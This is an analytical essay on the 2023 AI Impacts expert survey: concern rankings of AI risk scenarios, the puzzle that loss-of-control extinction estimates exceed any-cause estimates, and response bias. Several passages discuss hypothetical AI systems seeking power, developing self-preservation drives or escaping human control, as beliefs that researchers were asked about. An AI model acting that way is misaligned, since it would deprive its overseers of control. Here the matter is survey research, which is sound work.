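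Misuse still has the highest average under all these sortings. The four misuse scenarios have an average combined share of 78%. Most shares in the other groups are unpublished, but their upper limits can be worked out, because only one scenario outside the top five passed 50%, and it can't have passed 71%. The two misaligned-AI scenarios therefore average at most 61%, and the five structural ones at most 58%. Moving both false information and opinion manipulation into the misaligned group would raise its maximum to 72%, just below the 73% average of the two remaining misuse scenarios, authoritarian control and dangerous groups.

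These averages overstate the lead of misuse over structural harm. Inequality drew about as much concern as authoritarian control and dangerous groups, but milder scenarios, such as people spending less time together, lower the structural average. The misuse group has no mild scenarios, and its average might well have been lower if AI Impacts had added one about students cheating with chatbots.

So there are two things to explain: why the misuse scenarios all ranked high, and why the misaligned-AI scenarios did not.

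### Harms that people could already see

By October 2023, researchers had already seen AI-made deception. That May, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon had spread on social media. Police in China were already using facial recognition to track people, which made authoritarian control easy to picture. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples come easily to mind, and respondents had no comparable catastrophe to remember for the misaligned-AI scenarios.

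At least one respondent did put present harms first. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues that are happening right now". This is one person's view, and van Erven was criticizing the survey rather than explaining a set of ratings.

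Visibility can't be the whole explanation. Biased AI was at least as familiar as deepfakes. Grace and colleagues cite a 2018 article on sexist and racist AI, and researchers had been publishing on algorithmic discrimination for years. Yet the bias scenario had a lower combined share than any of the misuse scenarios. The dangerous-groups scenario had a combined share of 73%, although no group was publicly known to have built an engineered virus with AI's help.

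Later events also make this explanation look stronger than it was. DailyAI, a news site, cites AI-generated smears in Bangladesh's election as evidence of how deepfakes affect society, but that election took place in January 2024, more than two months after the survey closed.

### Harms that need little new technology

Respondents may also have worried about misuse because it seemed possible with existing tools, even if nobody had suffered the harm yet. Their forecasts lend this explanation some support. They expected that by 2028 AI would probably be able to produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. For 2043, 81% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems would talk like a human expert on most topics. Someone with those expectations would find it easy to believe that AI could flood the internet with convincing lies.

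Misuse also requires a person with bad intentions, and fraudsters, terrorists and dictators were around long before AI. For misaligned AI, by contrast, the harmful goal has to arise in the machine, through a process that many respondents may never have studied. DailyAI sums up one side of the debate over AI risk with the line "AI doesn't kill people, humans do". A researcher who thinks this way could find every misuse scenario more credible than either scenario about systems with the wrong goals.

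This fits the lower end of the list fairly well. The three scenarios with the smallest shares of "extreme concern" ratings all require AI far beyond what existed in 2023. Two involve near-full automation of labor, and in the third, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful.

The level of technology required explains the higher rankings less well. A system that could guide amateurs through designing a virus would presumably have to be much better than the chatbots of 2023, but that scenario ranked near the top. Bias and reduced contact between people ranked lower, although they required no new technology. Ill intent helps explain the difference, because someone has to choose to engineer a virus, while a hiring tool can be biased without anyone intending it. But inequality, which also needs no ill will, still reached 71%.

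Van Erven raises a related complaint, that the scenarios don't specify what the hypothetical AI can do or when it would exist. This probably affected some ratings more than others, because "deepfake" has a fairly clear meaning, whereas "a powerful AI system" could mean a better version of GPT-4 or something that outthinks all of humanity. A skeptical respondent who assumed the latter may have rated the scenario low for that reason alone.

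### Scenarios that stack up conditions

The eleven descriptions also differ in how much has to happen before they come true. The scenario on false information requires only that AI "makes it easy" to spread falsehoods, even if nobody believes them and no election result changes. Similarly, the scenario on dangerous groups requires only that AI lets them *make* powerful tools, whether or not they use them.

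The catastrophe scenario is more demanding. An AI system has to be powerful, its goals have to be wrong, and the combination has to end in catastrophe. The probability of all three is

P(all three) = P(powerful) × P(wrong goals, given powerful) × P(catastrophe, given both)

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 30%. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%, even though none of the steps seemed far-fetched. The same researcher might give a 99% chance that AI makes it easy to spread false information, because many people thought it already did.

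The literature often divides the problem this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* presents the basic argument as a series of claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: some systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those develop goals that conflict with human ones, and some of these seek power to achieve their goals.

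But a longer list of conditions should lower a rating only to the extent that respondents judged by likelihood. Including a catastrophe also makes the scenario far more severe, so someone who weighs likelihood by severity would rate a 12% chance of catastrophe above near-certain deepfakes. The size of this effect is unknown because the survey didn't establish how many respondents interpreted the question each way.

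There is also good evidence that people don't multiply probabilities in this way. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Mentioning the invasion made it easier to imagine how the break might come about.

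The catastrophe scenario's example, a system that develops and uses powerful weapons, could have had the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were professionals too, so AI researchers may not be immune to it, even if they are better at probability than most people. The wording probably made some difference, but it is hard to say in which direction it moved a given respondent.

Two scenarios on the list give this explanation some support. In both authoritarian control and economic powerlessness, ordinary people lose power to someone else. Authoritarian control, which requires rulers to use AI, got 73%, while economic powerlessness, which requires near-full automation and then a failure to share the benefits, got 47%. Other differences could account for the gap, including the late date that respondents expected for full automation.

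### Doubts that AI would seek power

The survey's question about eleven traits of AI in 2043 offers more direct evidence on this point. AI Impacts added the question in 2023, choosing traits that people often connect with risk, such as unpredictability, acting without direction and letting users get around safeguards.

Respondents thought most of the traits fairly likely. For example, 69% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would frequently surprise people. The exception was power-seeking, whose median answer was below "even chance". Grace and colleagues call this trait "arguably the most sinister" of the eleven because it is central to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's prominent argument for extinction-level danger.

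"Even chance" covered probabilities from 40% to 60%, so at least half of these respondents thought there was less than a 40% chance that any leading system would try to gain power by 2043. That is fairly skeptical, since a single such system anywhere in the world would have made the statement true.

On another question, about 2028, 61% of the 912 respondents thought users were unlikely or very unlikely to be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. As a group, the researchers expected AI to be opaque and surprising but still doubted that it would seek power, so their doubt can't come simply from confidence that people would be able to see what AI systems were doing.

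If doubt about power-seeking lowered the ratings of the two misaligned-AI scenarios, it should have had more effect on the one where humans lose their role in decisions. In that scenario the systems become very powerful, which suggests that they gain power they didn't start with. In the catastrophe scenario the system is powerful from the outset, and bad goals could be enough to cause a disaster without any attempt to gain more power. The published order is consistent with this, since the catastrophe scenario ranks seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned and the other ranks tenth. But a catastrophe is also worse than a reduced role in decisions, so the order would probably be the same even if doubt about power-seeking had no effect.

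A median below even chance doesn't mean respondents dismissed the risk. Someone who saw a 30% chance of power-seeking AI within twenty years would have chosen "unlikely", and 30% is hardly reassuring. The result helps explain why fewer respondents were concerned about misaligned AI than about deepfakes, which concerned 86%. It would be a poor explanation if almost no one were concerned, but every scenario concerned at least 30% of respondents.

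Other evidence suggests that the doubt is partly about timing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in "sufficiently advanced" AI, a statement that gave no date. Academics and industry staff gave nearly identical average answers, around 3.4 on a five-point scale, so the result wasn't due only to the few safety researchers in the sample. Some people who doubted that AI would seek power by 2043 might well have expected a more advanced system to do so later.

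Field also found that people who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that operators can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control. Someone who sees AI as a tool would expect almost all harm from it to come from the people using it. Asked an open question about misconceptions, one participant wrote that the pressing risk is not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people trace catastrophe to rogue AI instead of slow structural harms such as fake news and inequality.

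In the available surveys, those two answers are about the closest experts come to explaining a ranking like AI Impacts'. But there are only two, and Field selected them for publication without saying how common such views were.

Unfamiliarity may explain part of the doubt. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the idea that capable systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. Those who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. It is also unclear whether learning about the idea makes people worry or worried people are more likely to look it up. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Field's response rate was about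 10% and some of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

### Russell's argument and the charge of misunderstanding

The responses to Russell's argument suggest that researchers had not simply rejected the idea of misaligned AI. The problem was rated very important or higher by 54% and moderately important by 32%, and only 5% thought it wasn't a real problem.

Separating Russell's claim about badly specified objectives from the premise that capable systems will acquire resources makes the two results easier to reconcile. Most respondents to the question about 2043 accepted something like the claim about objectives when they said that AI would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals, but many of them doubted something like the claim about resources. Because AI Impacts presented the whole argument at once, a respondent persuaded only by the part on objectives could still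 call the problem very important.

Altogether, 70% of respondents thought it at least as valuable to work on Russell's problem today as on other problems in AI, and much of that other work concerns making AI more capable. The 70% includes 31% who thought it more valuable and 39% who thought it as valuable, so the 31% figure alone shouldn't be read as a sign of hidden doubt. Because the question compared Russell's problem with "other problems in AI" in general, the answers don't show whether respondents would rather have seen the effort go to deepfakes or bias.

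The importance ratings make it less likely that the misaligned-AI scenarios ranked low because researchers thought the underlying idea was nonsense. A respondent could, without contradiction, call the problem very important to solve and still give the scenarios a low rating, for example because they expected researchers to solve it in time.

However, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Another 29% said "somewhat", and 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all".

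The question about misunderstanding doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so someone who attributes fears about AI mostly to ignorance wouldn't necessarily rate the more futuristic scenarios low. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher might have been thinking of laypeople's fears from films like *The Terminator*, while having separate worries about badly specified objectives. Random assignment should make the groups asked about Russell's argument and about misunderstanding both representative of the 2,778 respondents. If they are, some researchers must hold both majority views, because 54% and 55% add up to more than 100%.

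"Misunderstandings" could also cover fears of misuse, since people can be as wrong about what deepfakes can do as about rogue machines. Unless "future risks" mainly made researchers think of misaligned AI, the 55% figure doesn't support the idea that they discounted that danger in particular. The phrase may have had that effect, but nothing in the published results confirms it.

### Press and public attention

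News coverage probably had some effect on the ratings. ChatGPT had come out less than a year before the survey, and journalists had written a great deal about what such tools would do to elections and trust. AI researchers read the same news as the public, and polls of Americans in 2023 also found very wide concern about false information.

However, the press was also covering misaligned AI. Fortune (2023) reported in April that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were among 1,300 signatories of an open letter demanding a six-month ban on creating more powerful AI. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DailyAI describes "a deluge of media coverage" in response, on subjects from murderous robots to out-of-control drones. If coverage alone had driven concern, the misaligned-AI scenarios should have worried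 more researchers than they did.

The earlier rounds of the survey provide a rough check. Public discussion of AI disaster grew enormously between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, but it evidently did not make the average researcher more alarmed about the long run. The mean probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who attributed concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding also changed little, from 59% to 55%.

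Press coverage could still have raised the ratings for one kind of danger and lowered them for the other. Researchers have little reason to doubt a report about a deepfake, because they can look at the fake themselves. A sensational story about killer robots may have annoyed the same researchers and made the topic seem less serious. This explanation is plausible, but it is difficult to prove wrong because it can account for a rise and a fall equally well.

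### What the public answers could test

The anonymized answers could settle some of this. The most promising comparison is between people's views of Russell's argument and their ratings of misaligned AI. If the survey software chose the groups independently, about 640 people should have given both. If those who called the problem in Russell's argument very important were no more worried about misaligned AI than the rest, skepticism about the idea would be a poor explanation for its low place. With that many people, a difference of around eight percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

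The best comparison would use the gap between each person's ratings of misuse and misaligned AI. Some people worry about everything, and they would probably call Russell's problem important and also rate deepfakes as an extreme concern. Using the gap removes much of that general tendency.

The same method would work for the question about misunderstanding, since about 325 people probably answered both questions. If respondents who thought concerns were mostly due to misunderstanding were discounting misaligned AI specifically, they should show a wider gap. This group is smaller, so only differences of about eleven points or more would be clear.

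Comparing respondents who expect HLMI early with those who expect it late could also test the idea that misuse needs little new technology. If the idea is right, the two groups should rate the danger of false information similarly, even if they rate misaligned AI very differently.

It may be impossible to check directly whether the people who doubted that AI would seek power were the ones who gave the misaligned-AI scenarios low ratings. In the survey, 1,345 people rated the scenarios, up to 667 judged the traits, and 675 answered a question on the ideal speed of AI progress. These numbers add up to 2,687, or 97% of all respondents, which suggests that each person received exactly one of the three. If so, nobody both rated the scenarios and judged the traits, and analysts would have to work indirectly, for example by checking whether doubts about power-seeking go with lower probabilities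 of extinction from loss of control.

The public answers are less helpful on visibility and press coverage, because the team didn't ask which harms respondents had come across or what they had read. Comparing regions might give a hint, since the news differs between countries, but so do many other things that shape opinions about AI. A later round with the same scenario question would be more useful, particularly if the news was focused on other dangers by then.

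An experiment could test how adding conditions to a scenario affects respondents' concern. AI Impacts already gives random groups of respondents different versions of other questions, and it could do the same with the scenarios. Half might read only that AI systems develop goals their makers did not intend, while the other half read the full description, which also mentions power and catastrophe. For the false information scenario, AI Impacts could instead add a condition, such as AI-made lies bringing down an elected government.

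## Extinction from loss of control and extinction from any AI cause

AI Impacts has already run a similar experiment on the extinction question instead of the scenarios. One random group of respondents estimated the probability that AI causes an extinction-level outcome in any way. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome. The second group gave higher probabilities, although one way for something to happen can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

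### Three versions of one question

All three versions of the question begin "What probability do you put on" and describe the same extinction-level outcome. In the version on any AI cause, the cause is "future AI advances". In the version on loss of control, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version adds "within the next 100 years" to the version on any AI cause.

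The first two versions date from 2022. Grace (2022) added them because the older question, about "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI, seemed in retrospect unclear about how bad those outcomes had to be. AI Impacts added the 100-year version in 2023. Each respondent saw at most one of the three versions, and nearly all also answered the older question. Dashes in the table mark figures that the published papers don't give.

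| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI cause | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 51% |
| Any AI cause within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |
| Any AI cause | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | – |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | – |
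| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | 48% |

In the text of their paper, Grace and colleagues describe the people in the last column as giving "greater than 10%", but their chart label is "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the loss-of-control group's median was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of the group had answered more than 10%.

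The answers varied widely, so the medians of 5% and 10% don't describe a consensus. Many respondents thought the danger negligible, while many others put it above one in six. For extinction from any AI cause, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Since people usually give round numbers, that range probably runs from 1% to 20%. For loss of control, the middle half spans 29 points, probably from 1% to 30%.

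The means for the two repeated questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, rising by 0.5 points for any AI cause and falling by 1.1 points for loss of control. So few people answered them in 2022 that chance could easily have produced either change.

### How a few answers double the median

The median estimate was 10% for extinction from loss of control and 5% for extinction from any AI cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that these medians exaggerate the difference because almost nobody answers 7%. Answers go straight from 5% to 10%, so the median does too. Grace made a similar point in 2022, noting that the median was close to the divide between the 5% and 10% answers.

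In the loss-of-control group, about 340 of the 661 people answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. In the group asked about any AI cause, about 620 of 1,321 answered 10% or more. If about 40 more had done so, the median would have risen to 10%. thezvi puts the "real" median at around 8%, without showing a calculation.

The means are a better guide to the size of the gap, because every answer affects them. They differ by 3.2 points, or about a fifth of the lower figure, which is much less than a doubling but still in the wrong direction.

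### A part that exceeds the whole

AI could bring about an extinction-level outcome because people lose control of it, because someone uses it to build a weapon, or in some other way. Let *L* stand for an outcome caused by loss of control and *O* for one with any other AI cause. Counting each possible disaster only once,

P(any AI cause) = P(*L*) + P(*O*)

Since P(*O*) can't be negative, P(*L*) can't exceed the total, and the two could be equal only if loss of control were the only route to disaster. AI Impacts acknowledged the problem when it published the 2022 results, describing the loss-of-control outcome as "necessarily less probable". Grace called its higher median "weirdly more".

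Each person answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The groups' answers could still contradict each other if the people who happened to get the loss-of-control version were already more pessimistic. In 2022, AI Impacts listed this kind of noise as one of two possible explanations.

The larger 2023 sample allows a better test of the noise explanation. The standard error of the difference between two means, which is the amount by which chance typically moves it, is

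√(SD₁²/*n*₁ + SD₂²/*n*₂)

For any AI cause, 23² divided by 1,321 is about 0.40. For loss of control, 26² divided by 661 is about 1.02. The square root of their sum, 1.42, gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the gap. The observed gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times that. If only sampling error separated the two groups' means, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% range for the gap is about 0.9 to 5.5 points.

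The same calculation for 2022 gives a gap of 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, which chance could explain fairly easily. So AI Impacts had good reason to suggest noise at the time. But the gap has now appeared twice in the same direction. Weighting each year by its precision gives a combined gap of about 3.5 points, more than three times its standard error of 1.1. (Some researchers may have answered in both years, so the two samples aren't completely separate.)

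The answers are heavily skewed, which does little harm to the standard error with hundreds of answers in each group but makes the 3.2-point difference in means harder to interpret, because a few people could have produced it. About 26 of the 661 people in the group (4%) would be enough, if each answered 90% when they would have answered 10% to the other version. But the top quarter of answers seems to have started at 30% for loss of control and 20% for any cause, which suggests that the difference was spread across more people.

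Comparing the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% keeps very high answers from skewing the result. The shares differ by about 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4. This is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance could explain the difference. Across both years and both measures, it seems more likely than not that the wording had a real but modest effect.

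The 100-year version's mean of 14.4%, by contrast, is consistent with the other two means. It is lower than the 16.2% for any AI cause without a deadline, as it should be. It is also lower than the 19.4% for loss of control, which is possible because people could lose control of AI after the 100 years have passed, for example in 2200.

### Why subtraction fails

It would be useful to know how much of the danger respondents attributed to loss of control and how much to misuse, accidents and everything else. The obvious method is to subtract one mean from the other:

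16.2% − 19.4% = −3.2%

Subtracting the estimate for loss of control from the estimate for any AI cause would give all the other causes together a negative probability. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since the whole 95% range is below zero. Dividing the first estimate by the second also gives an impossible result, because loss of control would then account for 120% of the danger.

The survey therefore can't show whether researchers think most extinction risk comes from losing control of AI, although the figures seem to suggest that they do. A respondent who gave 10% for any AI cause may have been thinking only of engineered viruses.

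The smallest possible inconsistency is 3.2 points, which assumes respondents saw no way other than loss of control for AI to cause such a disaster. If they instead attributed a third of the 16.2% to misuse and accidents, a consistent answer for loss of control would be 10.8%, and the actual answer would be 8.6 points too high.

### When naming a cause makes it seem likelier

AI Impacts' other explanation in 2022 was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. It can produce the conjunction effect seen in Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, who judged a more detailed event more likely than a simpler one that included it.

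Another experiment in the same 1983 paper is closer to the extinction question. One group of students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The first group's average estimate was 2.2%, and the second group's was 3.1%. As in the AI survey, different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause raised the answer, by about 40% for the students compared with 20% for the researchers.

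In 1994 Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed a more general account, known as support theory. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

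*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s* is the support. Spelling out what a broad description includes tends to increase its support. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler explained this by saying that a specific description can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and can make a possibility they already knew about more prominent in their minds. thezvi suggests similar explanations for the extinction answers, that the words about control either biased respondents or made them think for the first time about what might happen.

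If the wording reminded people of a real danger they had forgotten, the 19.4% is the better-considered answer and the 16.2% is too low. If it only made a familiar danger more vivid, the 19.4% is too high. The two means alone can't show which happened, because either raising the 16.2% or lowering the 19.4% would remove the contradiction.

AI researchers in October 2023 probably needed less reminding about loss of control than students did about Californian earthquakes. Half of them had also just rated the eleven scenarios, two of which describe misaligned AI. If naming a mechanism raises the answers, the gap between the two versions should be smaller among people who had already read the list than among people who hadn't. The survey is too small to test this. With each group split in half, the two gaps would have to differ by nearly five points to stand out from chance, and the overall gap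 is only 3.2 points.

### The puzzle of the lower "extremely bad" answers

The question on the overall value of HLMI produced a larger discrepancy. Respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9% in 2023. The mean across everyone who answered any version of the extinction question was about 16.6%. At least 2,560 people answered both questions, so random differences between groups can't explain the gap. Many of them must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than they had given all extremely bad outcomes a few minutes earlier.

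Grace and colleagues describe the answers as close, and infer that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or something similar. That fits the medians, which are 5% for both the value question and the question on any AI cause, and the 2022 means of 14% and 15.7%. It fits the 2023 means less well, because the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by five points while the extinction answers stayed the same.

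Some of these apparent contradictions may have reasonable explanations. A respondent might think that humanity could permanently lose power to AI systems and still live well under them, so disempowerment would not be an extremely bad outcome. AI might also cause a disaster before anyone builds HLMI. But the value question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which makes the higher extinction answers more puzzling, because anyone who doubts that it will exist should normally give a lower probability without that assumption.

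Support theory could also explain this gap. In the value question, respondents divided 100% among "extremely bad" and four other named outcomes. In the extinction question, AI Impacts didn't describe the alternative, which was that no such disaster happens.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. If extinction has a support of 1 and the undescribed alternative has a support of 5, the judged probability of extinction is 1/6, or about 17%. If naming loss of control raises the support for extinction to 1.2, the probability rises to 1.2/6.2, or about 19%. If naming the four other outcomes instead doubles the support for the alternative to 10, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%. It was easy to choose numbers that match the survey, so the match isn't evidence for the theory, but the example does show that the same habit of mind could push the answers in both directions.

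### Reading "if we cannot control it"

Some respondents may also have answered a different question from the one AI Impacts meant to ask. The intended quantity is the probability that people lose control of AI *and* that this causes an extinction-level outcome:

P(lose control and disaster) = P(lose control) × P(disaster, given loss of control)

A hurried reader might give only the last term, the chance of disaster *if* people can't control AI. For someone who sees a 30% chance of losing control and a 40% chance that this would end in disaster, the intended answer is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, but the conditional answer is 40%.

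A fairly small share of such readers could create the gap. If respondents who understood the question averaged 12% and those who read it conditionally averaged 40%, about one in four would have to be in the second group for the overall mean to be 19.4%. If the two averages were further apart, a smaller share would be enough.

Respondents could also have misread the question because it asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" before it reaches the word "causing". Someone who stopped reading closely halfway through would estimate the chance of losing control, whatever the consequences. The extinction question was the last substantive one in the survey, when respondents' attention may have been fading.

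The second half of the outcome, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", could have a similar effect even if respondents read the question correctly. A person who can never again control the most powerful systems in the world has arguably been disempowered already. Mentioning control brings this kind of outcome easily to mind, whereas "AI advances causing human extinction" may suggest weapons or epidemics. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" might bring different causes to mind, and reports that several respondents wrote in about outcomes other than literal extinction.

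All of these explanations could be partly true, and the published means aren't enough to distinguish them, though the full set of answers might help a little. Misreading by a minority should add high answers without changing the rest, while a more vivid description should also slightly raise some answers of 0% or 1%. The 25th percentile seems to have been 1% for both versions, which fits misreading somewhat better, but a small shift among such low numbers would be hard to see.

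AI Impacts could get much better evidence by splitting the question. It could ask a new group how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and how likely that loss would be to cause an extinction-level outcome, then multiply the two probabilities. If the result were well below 19.4%, misreading would be the likely explanation. To divide the total danger by cause, it could ask each person for one overall probability and then for the percentage of it due to loss of control. Support theory predicts that listing the causes would change the answers, but the parts would add up to the whole.

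Tim van Erven, the participant who regretted taking part, objected in Scientific American that the survey focuses on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism." The question about loss of control does include a rough mechanism, and respondents gave it higher probabilities than the general question. So the vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the general answers, and a more detailed scenario might well have produced higher figures. Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

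The contradiction matters little for that purpose. AI Impacts argues that if one group gives at least 5% for all time, another gives at least 5% for the next century and a third gives at least 5% for one specific cause, then the researchers as a whole put the total at 5% or more. The third group's answer is weak evidence if naming a cause inflates it, but the median is still 5% in the other two groups, which total 1,976 people.

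### Should a 10% chance mean extreme concern?

The extinction answers also seem to clash with the concern ratings. thezvi argues that anyone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should have "extreme" concern about it, and considers the survey contradictory because so many respondents gave that probability while deepfakes topped the list of worries. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so the argument is strong by that measure. But it assumes that respondents considered both likelihood and severity when rating their concern, and some may have considered only likelihood.

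Deepfakes could come first without contradiction, since a respondent could rate both deepfakes and misaligned AI as extreme concerns. The objection has to be that too few people were worried about misaligned AI. That depends on the share who rated the scenario in which badly set goals cause a catastrophe as a substantial or extreme concern. This share is unpublished but lies between 30% and 71%. Of those asked about loss of control, 51% gave it a probability of at least 10%. If the unpublished share were 35%, at least 16% of researchers would have given loss of control a probability of 10% or more while expressing little or no concern about the scenario. If it were 55%, there might be no such researchers. The discrepancy would be larger if only "extreme" ratings counted, as thezvi's argument requires.

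The different time spans may explain some of the apparent inconsistency in respondents' answers, since someone could expect the danger to arrive after the thirty-year rating period. But 41% of those asked about the next 100 years put the risk at 10% or more. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, the first thirty years carry a risk of about 3%, or an expected 250 million deaths. The explanation works better for someone who thinks AI could cause extinction only after HLMI arrives. If that happens in 2047, only six years of the rating period remain, and the risk within it falls to about 0.8%.

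The question was how much concern each scenario *deserves* over the next thirty years. A disaster expected in 2090 might deserve a lot of concern in the 2030s, when there is still time to prevent it. Respondents who read the question this way can't use the thirty-year limit to explain their answers.

Differences in wording give the respondents a better defense. None of the eleven scenarios mentions extinction. A "catastrophe" could be a power cut that kills thousands, and a reduced human role in decisions could be just regrettable. Someone who gave 10% for any AI cause might also divide it among several scenarios, with 4% for engineered viruses, 4% for misaligned AI and 2% for everything else. That person could reasonably rate the virus scenario an extreme concern, and 73% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about it. Dividing the 10% this way doesn't work for people who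 gave it specifically for loss of control, because terrorists engineering a virus isn't loss of control.

The fact that different people answered the two questions is a much less convincing explanation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so sampling error could account for a difference of a few percentage points between the groups, but not a large difference.

The spread of the answers matters more. The mean probability given for extinction through loss of control was 19.4%, but 49% of the group gave less than 10%, and about a quarter seem to have given 1% or less. A minority with very high answers pulled the mean up. The people who gave high probabilities may well be the same people who rated misaligned AI as an extreme concern. If so, the averages contradict each other even though almost every researcher's answers were consistent.

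thezvi also suggests two explanations that accept the contradiction as real. Respondents may have expressed concern for social reasons, naming the dangers that respectable people worry about. They had little to gain from this, because AI Impacts had told them that it would anonymize the results, although people can keep up appearances even to themselves. Or they may have had ordinary present-day AI in mind when rating the scenarios and far more capable systems in mind when estimating the chance of extinction. The order of the questions makes this second suggestion plausible, since extinction came up only after the ratings.

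The open data could show how many individuals were inconsistent. About 320 people should have both rated the scenarios and answered about loss of control, and roughly 165 of them should have given at least 10%. If nearly all of those 165 chose "extreme" for at least one of the two scenarios on misaligned AI, the objection would fail. If half of them chose "a little concern" or none for both, thezvi would have a strong case that respondents' probabilities and worries are inconsistent.

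An analyst could also compare the 165 with the roughly 155 who gave lower probabilities. Groups of that size would reveal a difference of about eleven percentage points in their ratings, so the comparison could detect a strong link between probability and concern but might miss a weak one. About 317 other people should have both rated the scenarios and answered the 100-year version, and their answers would show whether setting a deadline brings the two kinds of answer closer together. These comparisons would take a competent analyst very little time with the open-source code that Adamczewski wrote for AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

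## Who answered, and how reliable their judgment is

Even consistent answers would be a poor guide to these dangers if the researchers who responded were not typical of the field, or if AI researchers in general are bad at judging what AI will do.

### A 15% response rate

Of the 20,066 invitations, 1,607 bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 2,650 of those (95%) finished the survey. In 2022, the response rate was 17%, but only 73% of those who started the survey finished it.

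Of the researchers invited to take the survey, 15% responded, and 86% of those who responded were concerned about false information. From these figures alone, the share of everyone invited who had that concern could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the nonrespondents shared it, to 98%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires some evidence about the 85% who didn't respond.

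The response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A large survey with a normal response rate may still be biased.

The survey paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes of work, or roughly $200 an hour, which gave even people with no interest in AI risk enough reason to take part. But the payment may have introduced its own bias, since it probably appeals more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer at an AI company.

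The invitation was vague about the survey's topic, but it named some of the team and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed it. AI Impacts has some evidence that this made little difference. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

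Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so few probably left in protest at that subject. Grace also considers a worst case in which all those who dropped out later or skipped the extinction question were less worried than everyone who answered it. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

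### Comparing respondents with people who did not reply

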